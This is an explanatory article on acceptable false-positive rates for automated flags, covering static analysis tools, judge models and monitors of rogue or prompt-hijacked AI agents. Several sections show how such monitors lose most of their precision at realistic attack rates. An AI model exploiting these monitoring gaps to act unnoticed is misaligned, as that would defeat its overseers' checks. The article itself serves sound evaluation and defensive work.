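# Acceptable False-Positive Rates for Automated Flags in AI Safety Evaluation and Bug-Finding

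## What an automated flag is and how its errors are counted

An automated flag marks a particular case that a software tool has identified as having a problem that needs action. The case might be a line of code, the record of an AI model's behavior in a test, an exam question, or a command that an AI system is about to run. Software engineers and computer security teams have long used such tools, and language models have made them usable on more kinds of cases, because a model can read and assess a long document. Every such tool flags some harmless cases and misses some real problems. Whoever runs one has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for the problems it finds, and that decision requires an agreed way of counting the errors.

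In software and AI safety work, automated flags commonly mark bugs, misconduct by models, faulty benchmark questions and risky actions by agents. What happens after a flag varies a good deal between these kinds, and sometimes within one kind.

Bug-finding at Google covers most of the range. The company runs static analysis (programs that examine source code without executing it) on nearly every change its engineers propose. In a book chapter on the practice, Google describes a gray comment box beside the code under review that the developer may ignore. Some teams also turn on checks that block the change until someone fixes it. The strictest checks are in the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, where a flag makes the build fail.

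Flags for misconduct usually come from a judge model, a language model that reads another model's output and scores or labels it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such judges, gives the judge a task and a model's solution or sequence of steps, and asks whether the model misbehaved. In a safety evaluation, the natural next step after a flag is for a person to read the transcript. When the flag is on a question in a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an answer key), someone rechecks the question and may correct or remove it. Either change affects the scores of the models tested.

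Agents are models that act through tools such as mail clients, payment services and file systems. AlignmentCheck, a monitor for agents, uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action pursues a goal the user never set. A flag from such a monitor can block the action or go to an analyst afterward.

An unwanted comment wastes a few seconds of a developer's time, while a wrongly blocked payment does more harm, so no single error rate suits every flag. The right rate depends on the break-even probability, which is how likely a flag must be to be true before showing it does more good than harm. To weigh these harms, we first need to name the types of error.

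### Four outcomes, five measures

Any case that a tool examines ends up in one of four cells.

| | The case has the problem | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool flags it** | True flag (true positive) | False flag (false positive) |
| **The tool does not flag it** | Missed problem (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

Choosing the column for a case requires ground truth, the best available verdict on whether the case has the problem. That verdict can be wrong, which distorts the rates computed from the table.

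Five measures come out of the four cells:

- **Base rate**: cases with the problem, divided by all cases.
- **Recall**: true flags, divided by all cases with the problem. Other names are sensitivity, true positive rate and detection rate.
- **False-positive rate**: false flags, divided by all harmless cases.
- **Precision**: true flags, divided by all flags. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.
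- **False-alarm share**: false flags, divided by all flags. It equals one minus precision, and statisticians know it as the false discovery rate.

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table. A tester can therefore measure recall on a set of known problems and the false-positive rate on a set of known harmless cases, without knowing how common problems are in practice. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on the relative numbers of problems and harmless cases. Someone deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know its precision.

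### Getting precision from the other three

Suppose a tool examines N cases, the base rate is b, the recall is r and the false-positive rate is f. Then b × N cases have the problem, and the tool flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N cases are harmless, and the tool flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags makes N cancel:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

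This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given a problem into the probability of a problem given a flag. The rule is easier to do in one's head with odds. The odds that a flag is true equal the odds that a random case has the problem, multiplied by r / f.

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 evaluation transcripts contain real misconduct, a judge model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 900 of the bad transcripts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, so precision is about 8%.

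Better recall barely raises precision. If the judge caught all 1,000 bad transcripts at the same false-positive rate, precision would rise only to about 9%. Lowering f raises precision much more, as the next table shows for the same million transcripts with recall held at 90%.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
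| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

For nine in ten flags to be true, the judge can flag only about 100 of the 999,000 harmless transcripts, a false-positive rate near 0.01%. That is a hundredth of the 1% rate it started with. Such a low rate is hard to verify, because a test on a few thousand harmless transcripts would probably produce no false flags, or perhaps one.

### The same words for two different numbers

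Software engineers who quote a "false positive rate" usually mean the false-alarm share. The article *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* is a good example. It asks that checks shown in code review "produce less than 10% effective false positives", and glosses this as developers feeling that the check points to an actual issue at least 90% of the time. That is a statement about flags, with harmless code nowhere in the denominator. (The word "effective" adds a twist of its own, since it counts flags on which the developer took no positive action, whether or not the tool was right.)

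The habit has a practical reason. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of a bug-finding tool at the Chinese technology company Tencent, covers 433 alarms, of which 328 were false and 105 true. The false-alarm share is therefore 76%. These numbers aren't enough to compute the false-positive rate, because they leave out the places in the code where the tool correctly raised no alarm. It also isn't obvious whether to count those places by line, function or file.

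For the million transcripts, the two readings of a "10% false positive rate" give numbers of false flags that differ by a factor of about a thousand. If it means that 10% of flags are false, the 900 true flags come with 100 false ones, and a reviewer can trust most of the flags they open. If it means that the tool flags 10% of harmless transcripts, the same 900 true flags come with 99,900 false ones.

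The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. *AutoMonitor-Bench* defines it over benign cases, but *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) lists both "False Alarm Rate" and "False Positives Rate" as other names for the false discovery rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected the formulas that security researchers had published under "false alarm rate". Some divided false flags by the number of harmless cases, and others by the number of all flags. Several papers gave a formula for missed attacks instead. He also found a survey that compared such rates as if they measured the same thing. Readers need to know the denominator of a quoted rate to interpret it safely.

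### Axelsson and the base rate

In computer security, this reasoning goes back to Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which applied it to the automatic search for break-ins in computer logs. People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge what an alarm means, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. The paper illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, a positive result means only about a 1% chance of being ill.

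Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, which he groups in tens to make 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day. If it also catches both intrusions, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the figure is 58%. Even a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, reducing precision to about 2%. Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point.

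He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks. In published test results, several systems missed his target of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of between ten and a thousand, though a few came close on particular data. He acknowledged that his input probabilities were subjective guesses and asked for real measurements. The argument still holds with different inputs, as long as harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

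Erbacher repeated the exercise with a 2011 figure for network traffic, 2.5 terabytes arriving per day. He assumed a tool that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and analysts who can each check 12 alerts an hour. The tool would produce about 443,000 false flags an hour and need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. These numbers are so high partly because he counted packets, and he grants that counting whole sessions makes the problem milder. The choice of unit deserves more attention than it usually gets. A judge model with a 1% false-positive rate per verdict would be expected to raise many more false flags if it gives a verdict on every step of a transcript than if it gives a single verdict at the end.

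### Why accuracy and ROC curves hide the problem

Accuracy is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that the tool gets right. In the transcript example, the judge gets 900 bad and 989,010 harmless transcripts right, for an accuracy of 99.0%. A tool that never flags anything catches no bad transcripts but scores higher, at 99.9%, because almost all the transcripts are harmless.

Accuracy can stay the same while precision changes, even on a small test set. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a toy example with 20 cases, where recall stays at 60% and the false-positive rate at 40%. Precision is 0.6 with ten problems and ten harmless cases, but 0.33 with five problems and fifteen harmless cases. Accuracy is 0.6 in both.

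Accuracy also doesn't show whether a tool's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran language models as content moderators on sets with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B was 54% accurate and flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B was 68% accurate and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, has a similar weakness on balanced sets, where half the items should be flagged. A model that flags everything in such a set scores 0.667. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which pairs ethical with unethical sequences of actions, one very small model got that same score in all five subject areas, well above three models built as safety filters.

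Most tools give each case a score and flag those above some cutoff. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible cutoff. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random problem case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Recall is calculated only from problem cases and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so the base rate doesn't affect the curve or the AUROC.

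*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors of agents that had started to follow instructions an attacker had planted in material the agents read. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At the cutoff chosen from its training data, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. Those rates would give a precision of 80% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. A better detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, reached 24% precision.

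Test sets in this field rarely look like the 2% case. Across the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, does calculate precision, and finds that about 60% of its best monitor's alerts are true. It calls its base rate of 8.1% realistic. That may be true for some deployments, but if 1 session in 1,000 were rogue, the same monitor, with its recall of 95.4% and false-positive rate of 5.6%, would have a precision under 2%.

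The formula gives the correct precision at a new base rate only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and the false-positive rate often changes. The simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A false-positive rate depends on both the tool and the harmless cases it was tested on, so a team whose everyday traffic looks more suspicious than the test set should expect a higher rate.

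## Working out how many false alarms are worth having

OpenAI has an AI model review every code change that its engineers propose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how the company built this reviewer, and give an expression for the value of showing a developer one suspected bug:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

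The verification cost isn't multiplied by a probability because somebody has to check the finding whether or not it is right. The last term covers any further damage from a wrong finding, such as a developer "repairing" code that already worked. The OpenAI team publishes no figures for these costs and calls its own balance of precision and recall an "opinionated guess". A team that supplies its own figures can still use the expression to calculate a break-even probability.

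### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that a flag is true, S the cost saved by catching the problem, V the verification cost and F the further damage of a false alarm. Showing the flag gains pS − V − (1 − p)F on average. The gain is zero when p(S + F) = V + F, so the break-even probability is

p* = (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that catching a bug in review saves two hours of later debugging, that checking a flag takes 15 minutes, and that a false flag wastes another 10, perhaps because the developer asks a colleague about it. In minutes of labor, S = 120, V = 15 and F = 10, so p* is 25/130, or about 19%. A true flag saves a net 105 minutes and a false one wastes 25, so the developer breaks even at about four false flags for each true one. If the bug is minor and catching it saves only 30 minutes, p* is 25/40, or 62.5%, because a true flag saves a net 15 minutes, which doesn't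 make up for even one false flag.

If S is no larger than V, even a flag certain to be true brings no gain. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar point about stylistic remarks, such as noting a typo in a personal research notebook.

V is easy to set too low. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz (2025) recalled comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong and recognized as right only after an hour of digging. With V at 60 minutes, a flag for the two-hour bug must be at least 54% likely to be true to be worth having. Some of that time goes into supplying context the tool lacked. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) attributed incorrect AI comments to the tool missing unwritten project knowledge, and code or documents outside the change under review.

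The formula can also be used to work out how much time a team's threshold assumes a caught bug saves. A team that insists on 90% certainty for every flag, with V at 15 and F at 10, is acting as though a caught bug saved less than 18 minutes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) objects to ad hoc thresholds in medicine because each one contains tacit assumptions about the harm done by each kind of error, and those assumptions may not be sensible.

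### The weakest flag and the average flag

The break-even probability applies to each flag separately. If a team shows every flag above p*, the weakest one is barely worth showing, and the average precision of the set is higher than p*. With a p* of 19%, the team should therefore expect fewer than 81% of the flags it shows to be false.

GrammaTech, which sells static analysis tools, gives an example of the difference in *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments*. One configuration of a tool reports 40 real defects and 10 false ones, and a noisier one reports 50 of each. The noisier setting's precision is 50%, well above 19%, but it adds only 10 real defects for 40 more false reports, so the extra flags are just 20% likely to be true. With S at 120 minutes, the two settings save almost the same amount of time, 3,950 minutes for the quiet one and 4,000 for the noisy one. With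 S at 30, the quiet setting saves 350 minutes and the noisy one loses 500.

In GrammaTech's experience, users almost always prefer the quiet setting. On these numbers, they lose very little by choosing it when bugs are serious, and it is clearly the right choice when bugs are minor.

Current AI reviewers fall on both sides of the 19% line. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared a new review tool with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a benchmark with 1,505 reference comments. The new tool had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%. Two Claude Code setups had a higher recall, 23–29%, but only 7–8% of their comments matched a reference comment. If 8% were the true precision, 100 comments would lose about 24 hours of labor with S at 120 minutes. The true precision is probably higher, because a correct finding missing from the reference set counts as false. None of these tools would reach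 the 62.5% needed for minor bugs. OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of its reviewer's comments in daily use, which would also fall short if every change meant a true flag.

### The same rule in machine learning and medicine

OpenAI's expression is a special case of a general rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts with a table of four costs, one for each combination of prediction and truth, and picks the prediction with the lowest expected cost. It can then be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the threshold when only errors have a cost as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a miss. The break-even formula gives the same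 answer, F / (S + F), when V is zero.

Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different starting points. A team might count 120 minutes saved for a caught bug and another 120 minutes lost for a missed one, even though these are the same two hours. Counting them twice would lower the break-even probability in the first example from 19% to 10%, and the team would show flags that waste its time.

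Doctors face a similar choice when a test suggests cancer and the next step is a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Vickers and Elkin, starts from the probability of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The same odds give the price of a false positive in the formula for net benefit, where n is the number of patients:

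net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p* / (1 − p*)

Net benefit shows how much the choice of setting depends on the exact values of S, V and F. For GrammaTech's two settings, the noisy one is better when p* is below 20%, and the quiet one is better between 20% and 80%. Above 80%, the team does best with the tool off. People who can't agree on S, V and F to the minute may still agree on which of these ranges p* falls in.

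Running the tool also uses resources on every case, flagged or not, and neither V nor F includes them. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) account for the equivalent in medicine by subtracting a separate "test harm" from the net benefit.

### How the answer changes with the action

The same guide notes that a threshold of 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but might be plausible for a skin biopsy. The break-even probability for an automated flag also depends on what the flag triggers. The next table uses invented figures, in minutes, for a problem that would waste 600 minutes if nobody caught it.

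| Action after the flag | V | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment that the developer may ignore | 5 | 5 | 1.7% |
| A human review of a transcript | 30 | 10 | 6.6% |
| A blocked agent action, until someone checks it | 15 | 120 | 19% |
| A delayed release | 240 | 300 | 60% |

Most of the harm from blocking an action is counted in F, because work stops while the user waits. Delaying a release takes up many people's time even if the flag is correct. The table assumes that every action taken on a true flag prevents the whole loss, which overstates the benefit of comments. If developers ignore half of the true comments, S falls to 300 and the break-even probability doubles to 3.3%.

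A suspicion too weak to delay a release can still be strong enough to justify reading a transcript. If there is a 10% chance of a real problem, the team in the table should send the transcript to a reviewer but not delay the release. The reviewer's findings will raise or lower that probability, and the team can then compare it with the 60% needed for a delay.

The same action can also cost more in some cases than in others. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. With one fixed cutoff, it would refuse too many small payments or too few large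 ones.

### When reviewers run out of time

The calculations so far count only the time spent checking each flag, which is correct while reviewers have time to spare. A reviewer who has six hours a day for flags and takes 15 minutes on each can check 24 a day. If the tool raises 30 a day, the backlog grows by six a day. After 20 working days it is 120 flags, or five days of checking.

At that point, checking one flag means leaving another unread. If all the flags have the same costs, the reviewer should check the 24 most likely to be true each day, and the effective cutoff rises to the probability of the 24th. If that flag is 40% likely to be true, flags at 25% go unread, even though they are above the 19% break-even probability and would be worth checking on a quieter day.

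Delays start before the reviewer reaches full capacity. If flags arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as the average checking time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of the reviewer's time spent checking flags. The average wait is 75 minutes at 20 flags a day and 345 minutes, nearly a full day of reviewing, at 23. A late flag is usually worth less, because by then the code may have shipped or the agent may have finished its task.

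When real problems are rare, review capacity nearly determines the false-positive rate. A team with 10,000 transcripts a day and time for 24 checks can flag about 0.24% of the harmless ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that operators in practice set the rate by review capacity rather than by a precision target. But using all of that capacity isn't always worthwhile. If one of the 10,000 transcripts is bad, at most one of the 24 checks will find it, and with V at 15 and F at 10, the checks are worthwhile only if finding it saves nearly ten hours.

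Companies can also respond to a full queue by skipping human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where AI sped up coding while review capacity stayed fixed. The share of proposed changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

### Checkers for training and for developers

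Human checking time also explains much of the difference between a reviewer for developers and a checker for training. In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes several solutions to a task, an automated checker scores them, and training makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody reads the verdicts one by one, so V is close to zero. A false flag means a correct solution loses its reward, and if the checker misses an error, the model can learn to repeat it.

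Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept over-sensitive checkers in training, where they prioritize catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms. Those checkers can also use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to infer the intent behind ambiguous code, and users will bypass it if it raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI gave up some recall there for precision. The team warns against using one checker for both jobs, because a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may learn overly cautious or stylized habits that frustrate users.

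Research on training with faulty checkers gives this policy partial support. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modeled the process mathematically and tested it by training a small model on Python tasks. If a flag marks a solution as wrong, their analysis requires recall to exceed the false-positive rate for learning to occur. A checker that catches 95% of wrong solutions and flags 30% of correct ones easily meets this condition, and its errors mainly slow learning. The slowdown can be considerable. In the mathematical model, the share of wrong solutions eventually falls as 1/t² over training time t if the checker never flags a correct solution, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

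In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) randomly chose groups of solutions to the same problem and inverted every test result in each chosen group. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score with unaltered results, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. The errors were redrawn each time, so the experiment doesn't cover a checker that always rejects the same kind of valid answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes this problem in mathematics, where rigid matching rules reject many valid answers and leave the model with no reward to learn from. Plesner et al. say their results can't establish a general preference between precision and recall, so the case for over-sensitive checkers still rests mainly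 on missed problems being worse than false alarms.

### When a miss could be catastrophic

Some people would reject OpenAI's decision to give up recall for precision wherever a miss could be disastrous. Ling and Sheng give the example of airport security, where missing a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent passenger. The formula fits this view, since p* shrinks as S grows. If a miss would lead to 10,000 hours of work, with V at 15 minutes and F at 10, a flag is worth checking even if its chance of being true is only 1 in 24,000.

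GrammaTech argues for more recall even with ordinary bugs. It assumes that checking a warning takes ten minutes, at $75 an hour, and that each bug has a 5% chance of causing a $40,000 incident. Fixing a bug takes 4 hours early in development and 20 hours after release. Catching a bug early therefore saves $3,200 on average, while checking a warning costs $12.50. If false alarms did no further damage, a warning would be worth checking even if it had only a 0.4% chance of being true.

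Yet the same model includes a hypothetical tool with 95% recall and 10% precision that loses money. With 100 bugs in the code, it would report 95 of them among 950 warnings. The tool would cost $20,000 and checking every warning about $12,000, so reviewers would need to recognize about ten of the 95 bugs to cover the cost. They recognize slightly fewer than that because the model assumes that people who see mostly false reports get worse at recognizing the real ones. GrammaTech didn't measure this effect, but the argument for maximizing recall regardless of false positives fails to account for it.

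If false alarms make reviewers miss true flags, F grows along with S. Suppose a reviewer gets ten true flags a month, and each false flag lowers the chance of recognizing each true one by 0.1 percentage points. One false flag then adds 1% of S to F, on top of any wasted time, so p* can't fall below about 1%, however large S becomes. If each false flag lowers recognition by a full percentage point, the minimum is about 9%.

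S is also very hard to estimate for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster would destroy a million hours of work, and the chance that an uncaught problem leads to it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. S is then anywhere from 1,000 hours to one hour, and p* from 0.04% to 36%. This uncertainty doesn't justify a strict cutoff, because giving the two extremes equal weight makes S about 500 hours and p* about 0.08%, close to the lower end. But the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the pessimistic guess gets, and everyday data can do little to settle that. In her talk, Trębacz raised a related worry that relying on metrics from practical use could bias a team toward what it can measure and away from the worst case.

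One way to limit both problems is to give rare, high-stakes flags their own small share of reviewing time, so that their false alarms do less damage to trust in everyday flags. Setting aside 4 of the 24 daily checks takes an hour a day and covers 1,000 flags in a year of 250 working days. If 1% of those flags are true, the reviewer finds ten real problems. With V at 15 minutes and F at 10, this is worth doing if finding each problem saves more than about 42 hours.

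## What share of false alarms developers accept

The break-even calculation assumes that somebody reads each flag and acts on the true ones. Developers who lose patience with a tool stop reading its flags, so even the true ones save nothing. A team therefore also needs to know how many false alarms its developers will tolerate. Google sets a 10% limit for warnings in code review, but the limit applies to effective false positives, which are flags after which the developer took no positive action. Their share can be very different from the share of flags that are technically wrong.

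### Effective false positives

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* distinguishes effective false positives from technical errors. A flag that reports a real fault is an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand the message and does nothing. If a tool wrongly reports a bug but the developer makes the suggested change anyway because it makes the code easier to read, the flag doesn't count as an effective false positive.

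Developers misunderstood the warnings from a check that Google wrote in 2014 for a function that inserts values into a text template. The function recognizes only the placeholder %s, and the check flagged calls that passed too many values. About once a week, a developer complained that the check was wrong because the template had as many placeholders as values. The check was right every time, because the developer had used placeholders that the function doesn't support. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to say that only %s works, without changing what the check detected.

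Poor wording can cause most complaints about a check. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that misread messages caused 75% of the bug reports developers filed against one of Google's analyzers. The paper also describes tools that look for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordination. These tools rely on notes developers add to the code, so a warning may mean only that a note is missing. Researchers usually count such a warning as correct, but some developers call it false because the program has no bug.

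### Tricorder and the 10% limit

Tricorder is the platform that runs Google's analyzers on proposed code changes and posts the results as comments in code review. Before adding an analyzer, the Tricorder team runs it on existing code and checks a sample of its results by hand. Once it is live, anyone who dislikes a comment can click "Not useful", which also lets them report a bug to the analyzer's owners. Reviewers can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a change, and authors can click "Apply fix" if the comment includes a ready-made correction. Sadowski and colleagues calculate a rate from these clicks:

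not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

In the 2015 account, an analyzer that reaches 10% goes on probation, and its author has to show progress on the problem. The team may switch it off immediately if it exceeds 25%. In the stricter 2018 account, the team disables any analyzer above 10% until its author improves it, but has rarely had to remove one permanently. Most analyzers stay well below the limit. Tricorder's overall rate was typically about 5% in 2014, and the most successful analyzers had rates of 0–3%.

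The clicks also help authors find faults in their analyzers. An analyzer that checks documentation comments in Java code had already been on probation once when a new bug caused a jump in "Not useful" clicks in week 24 of 2014. Its author traced the bug through the click logs and complaints, and the fix was released in week 33.

The 10% figure is a rule of thumb that worked at Google, and it didn't come from an experiment on how many false alarms developers will tolerate. According to a footnote in the 2018 article, its first author chose the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", though the article adds that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. Sadowski and colleagues say that it matches the threshold at Coverity, which sells a static analysis tool, but Coverity's target was below 20%.

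Google is much stricter about compiler errors, which make the build fail. A compiler check must produce no effective false positives, and the errors it reports must be easy to understand and fix and concern only correctness, not style. Before enabling a check, the team fixes every existing instance of the problem in Google's codebase so that old code doesn't break anyone's build. Compiler warnings wouldn't break builds, but Google found that its developers ignored them.

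### What developers say they would accept

For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey and received 375 responses. They asked for the largest "false positive rate" a developer would tolerate, using the term to mean the false-alarm share, or the percentage of a tool's results that could be false.

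| False-alarm share | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

The median limit is therefore somewhere between 5% and 15%, which fits Google's 10%. Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for no more than 15–20% false alarms. This is lenient, since by their own figures more than half of the respondents would reject a tool at 15% and three-quarters would reject one at 20%.

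Other answers in the survey make these limits look less firm. Christakis and Bird asked developers to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed problems, and 49.3% chose fewer false alarms. But when developers ranked 15 possible complaints about analysis tools, too many false positives came third and missing too many issues came second from last. False positives may rank higher because users see every false alarm but rarely learn about bugs the tool missed.

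Only 9% of respondents had stopped using static analysis, mostly because their team's policy changed, they moved to a team that didn't use it, or they couldn't find a tool that suited their work. False alarms weren't among these three main reasons. The survey covers one company, and four in five of the people invited didn't answer. What people say they would tolerate may also differ from what they tolerate in practice.

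Coverity aims for a false-alarm share below 20% in its established checks, and it usually accepts missing some bugs to keep false alarms down. In its experience with customers, a share above 30% easily causes problems. People start to ignore the tool and dismiss complicated true reports as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity also dropped some kinds of analysis because customers found the results too hard to understand.

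The company also found that the first few reports matter far more than later ones, and that people tend to dismiss a tool if roughly the first three are false. If errors were independent, the chance of three false reports in a row would be 0.8% at a false-alarm share of 20%, 2.7% at 30% and 12.5% at 50%. The real chances are probably higher, because one faulty rule can produce a run of false reports. A team can reduce this risk without losing recall by showing new users the flags most likely to be correct first.

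Users of security scanners complain about false alarms too. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on tools that search source code for vulnerabilities. Over two-thirds of the papers mentioned false positives as a recurring problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mentioned poorly presented output, the next most common complaint. The review didn't assess how serious each problem was, so a team can't use it to decide whether 10% or 30% false positives would be too many.

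### The same analysis at a different time

A low false-alarm share doesn't guarantee that developers will respond. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company first deployed Infer, its tool for finding crashes, memory errors and similar bugs. Infer ran every night on the whole codebase of Facebook's Android app, and its team assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues.

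The team then ran the same analysis on each proposed change and posted the results in code review. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the share of false alarms stayed the same. Facebook's developers offered two explanations. During code review they are already thinking about the code, so they don't have to drop other work and recall how it works, as they do with a report about old code. The comment also goes to the person who just wrote the change, whereas it is hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, since the author may have left the company.

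Timing may not explain the whole difference. In code review, Infer normally reported only problems that the change introduced, while the nightly run also found old ones. Bugs that have survived in running code for months are more likely to be harmless in practice. At Google, surveyed developers considered 74% of the issues flagged by the compiler to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already checked in. Google attributes this to testing and code review, which had already caught many of the errors by then.

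Posting warnings in code review isn't always enough either. Google posted warnings from an earlier tool, FindBugs, in code review but stopped in 2011 when it replaced its code review system. One of the two main reasons was that effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

### An ignored flag can still be true

Google also left many true FindBugs warnings unfixed. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of its engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 (44%), but fixed only 640 (16%). Counting every unfixed warning as false would put the false-alarm share at 84%, even though the engineers thought 44% of the warnings deserved a bug report. Google concluded that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Developers may also leave a true warning alone because the repair is risky or would take a lot of work, or because they don't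 understand the message.

Tricorder's click data has a different weakness, because it leaves out developers who ignore a comment. On an average day in the 2015 data, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings and received 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the findings never appeared in a review because they concerned unchanged lines, and Google couldn't measure how many of the remaining findings developers looked at. Many developers also reported fixing problems in their own editor without clicking anything.

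The next table uses invented figures for 100 comments from one check to show how far the measures can diverge. In this example, every code change follows a click on "Please fix" or "Apply fix".

| What the developer does | The problem is real | The problem isn't real |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the code | 45 | 5 |
| Clicks "Not useful" | 1 | 4 |
| Nothing | 25 | 20 |

Of these 100 comments, 29 are wrong, so the false-alarm share is 29%. Developers took no positive action after 50 of the comments, so the effective false-positive rate is 50%. The not-useful rate is 5 out of 55 clicks, or 9%, so the check would not be put on probation.

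The same problem makes it hard to compare OpenAI's AI code reviewer with Google's checks. Developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. By Google's definition, the other 47.3% would be effective false positives, nearly five times Google's limit. But Trębacz and colleagues also report that more than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, and by that measure the reviewer looks much closer to Google's standard. Like Tricorder's clicks, these reactions come only from people who chose to respond. Neither figure measures the share of comments that were correct. A developer may change code in response to a wrong comment because the suggested version is easier to read.

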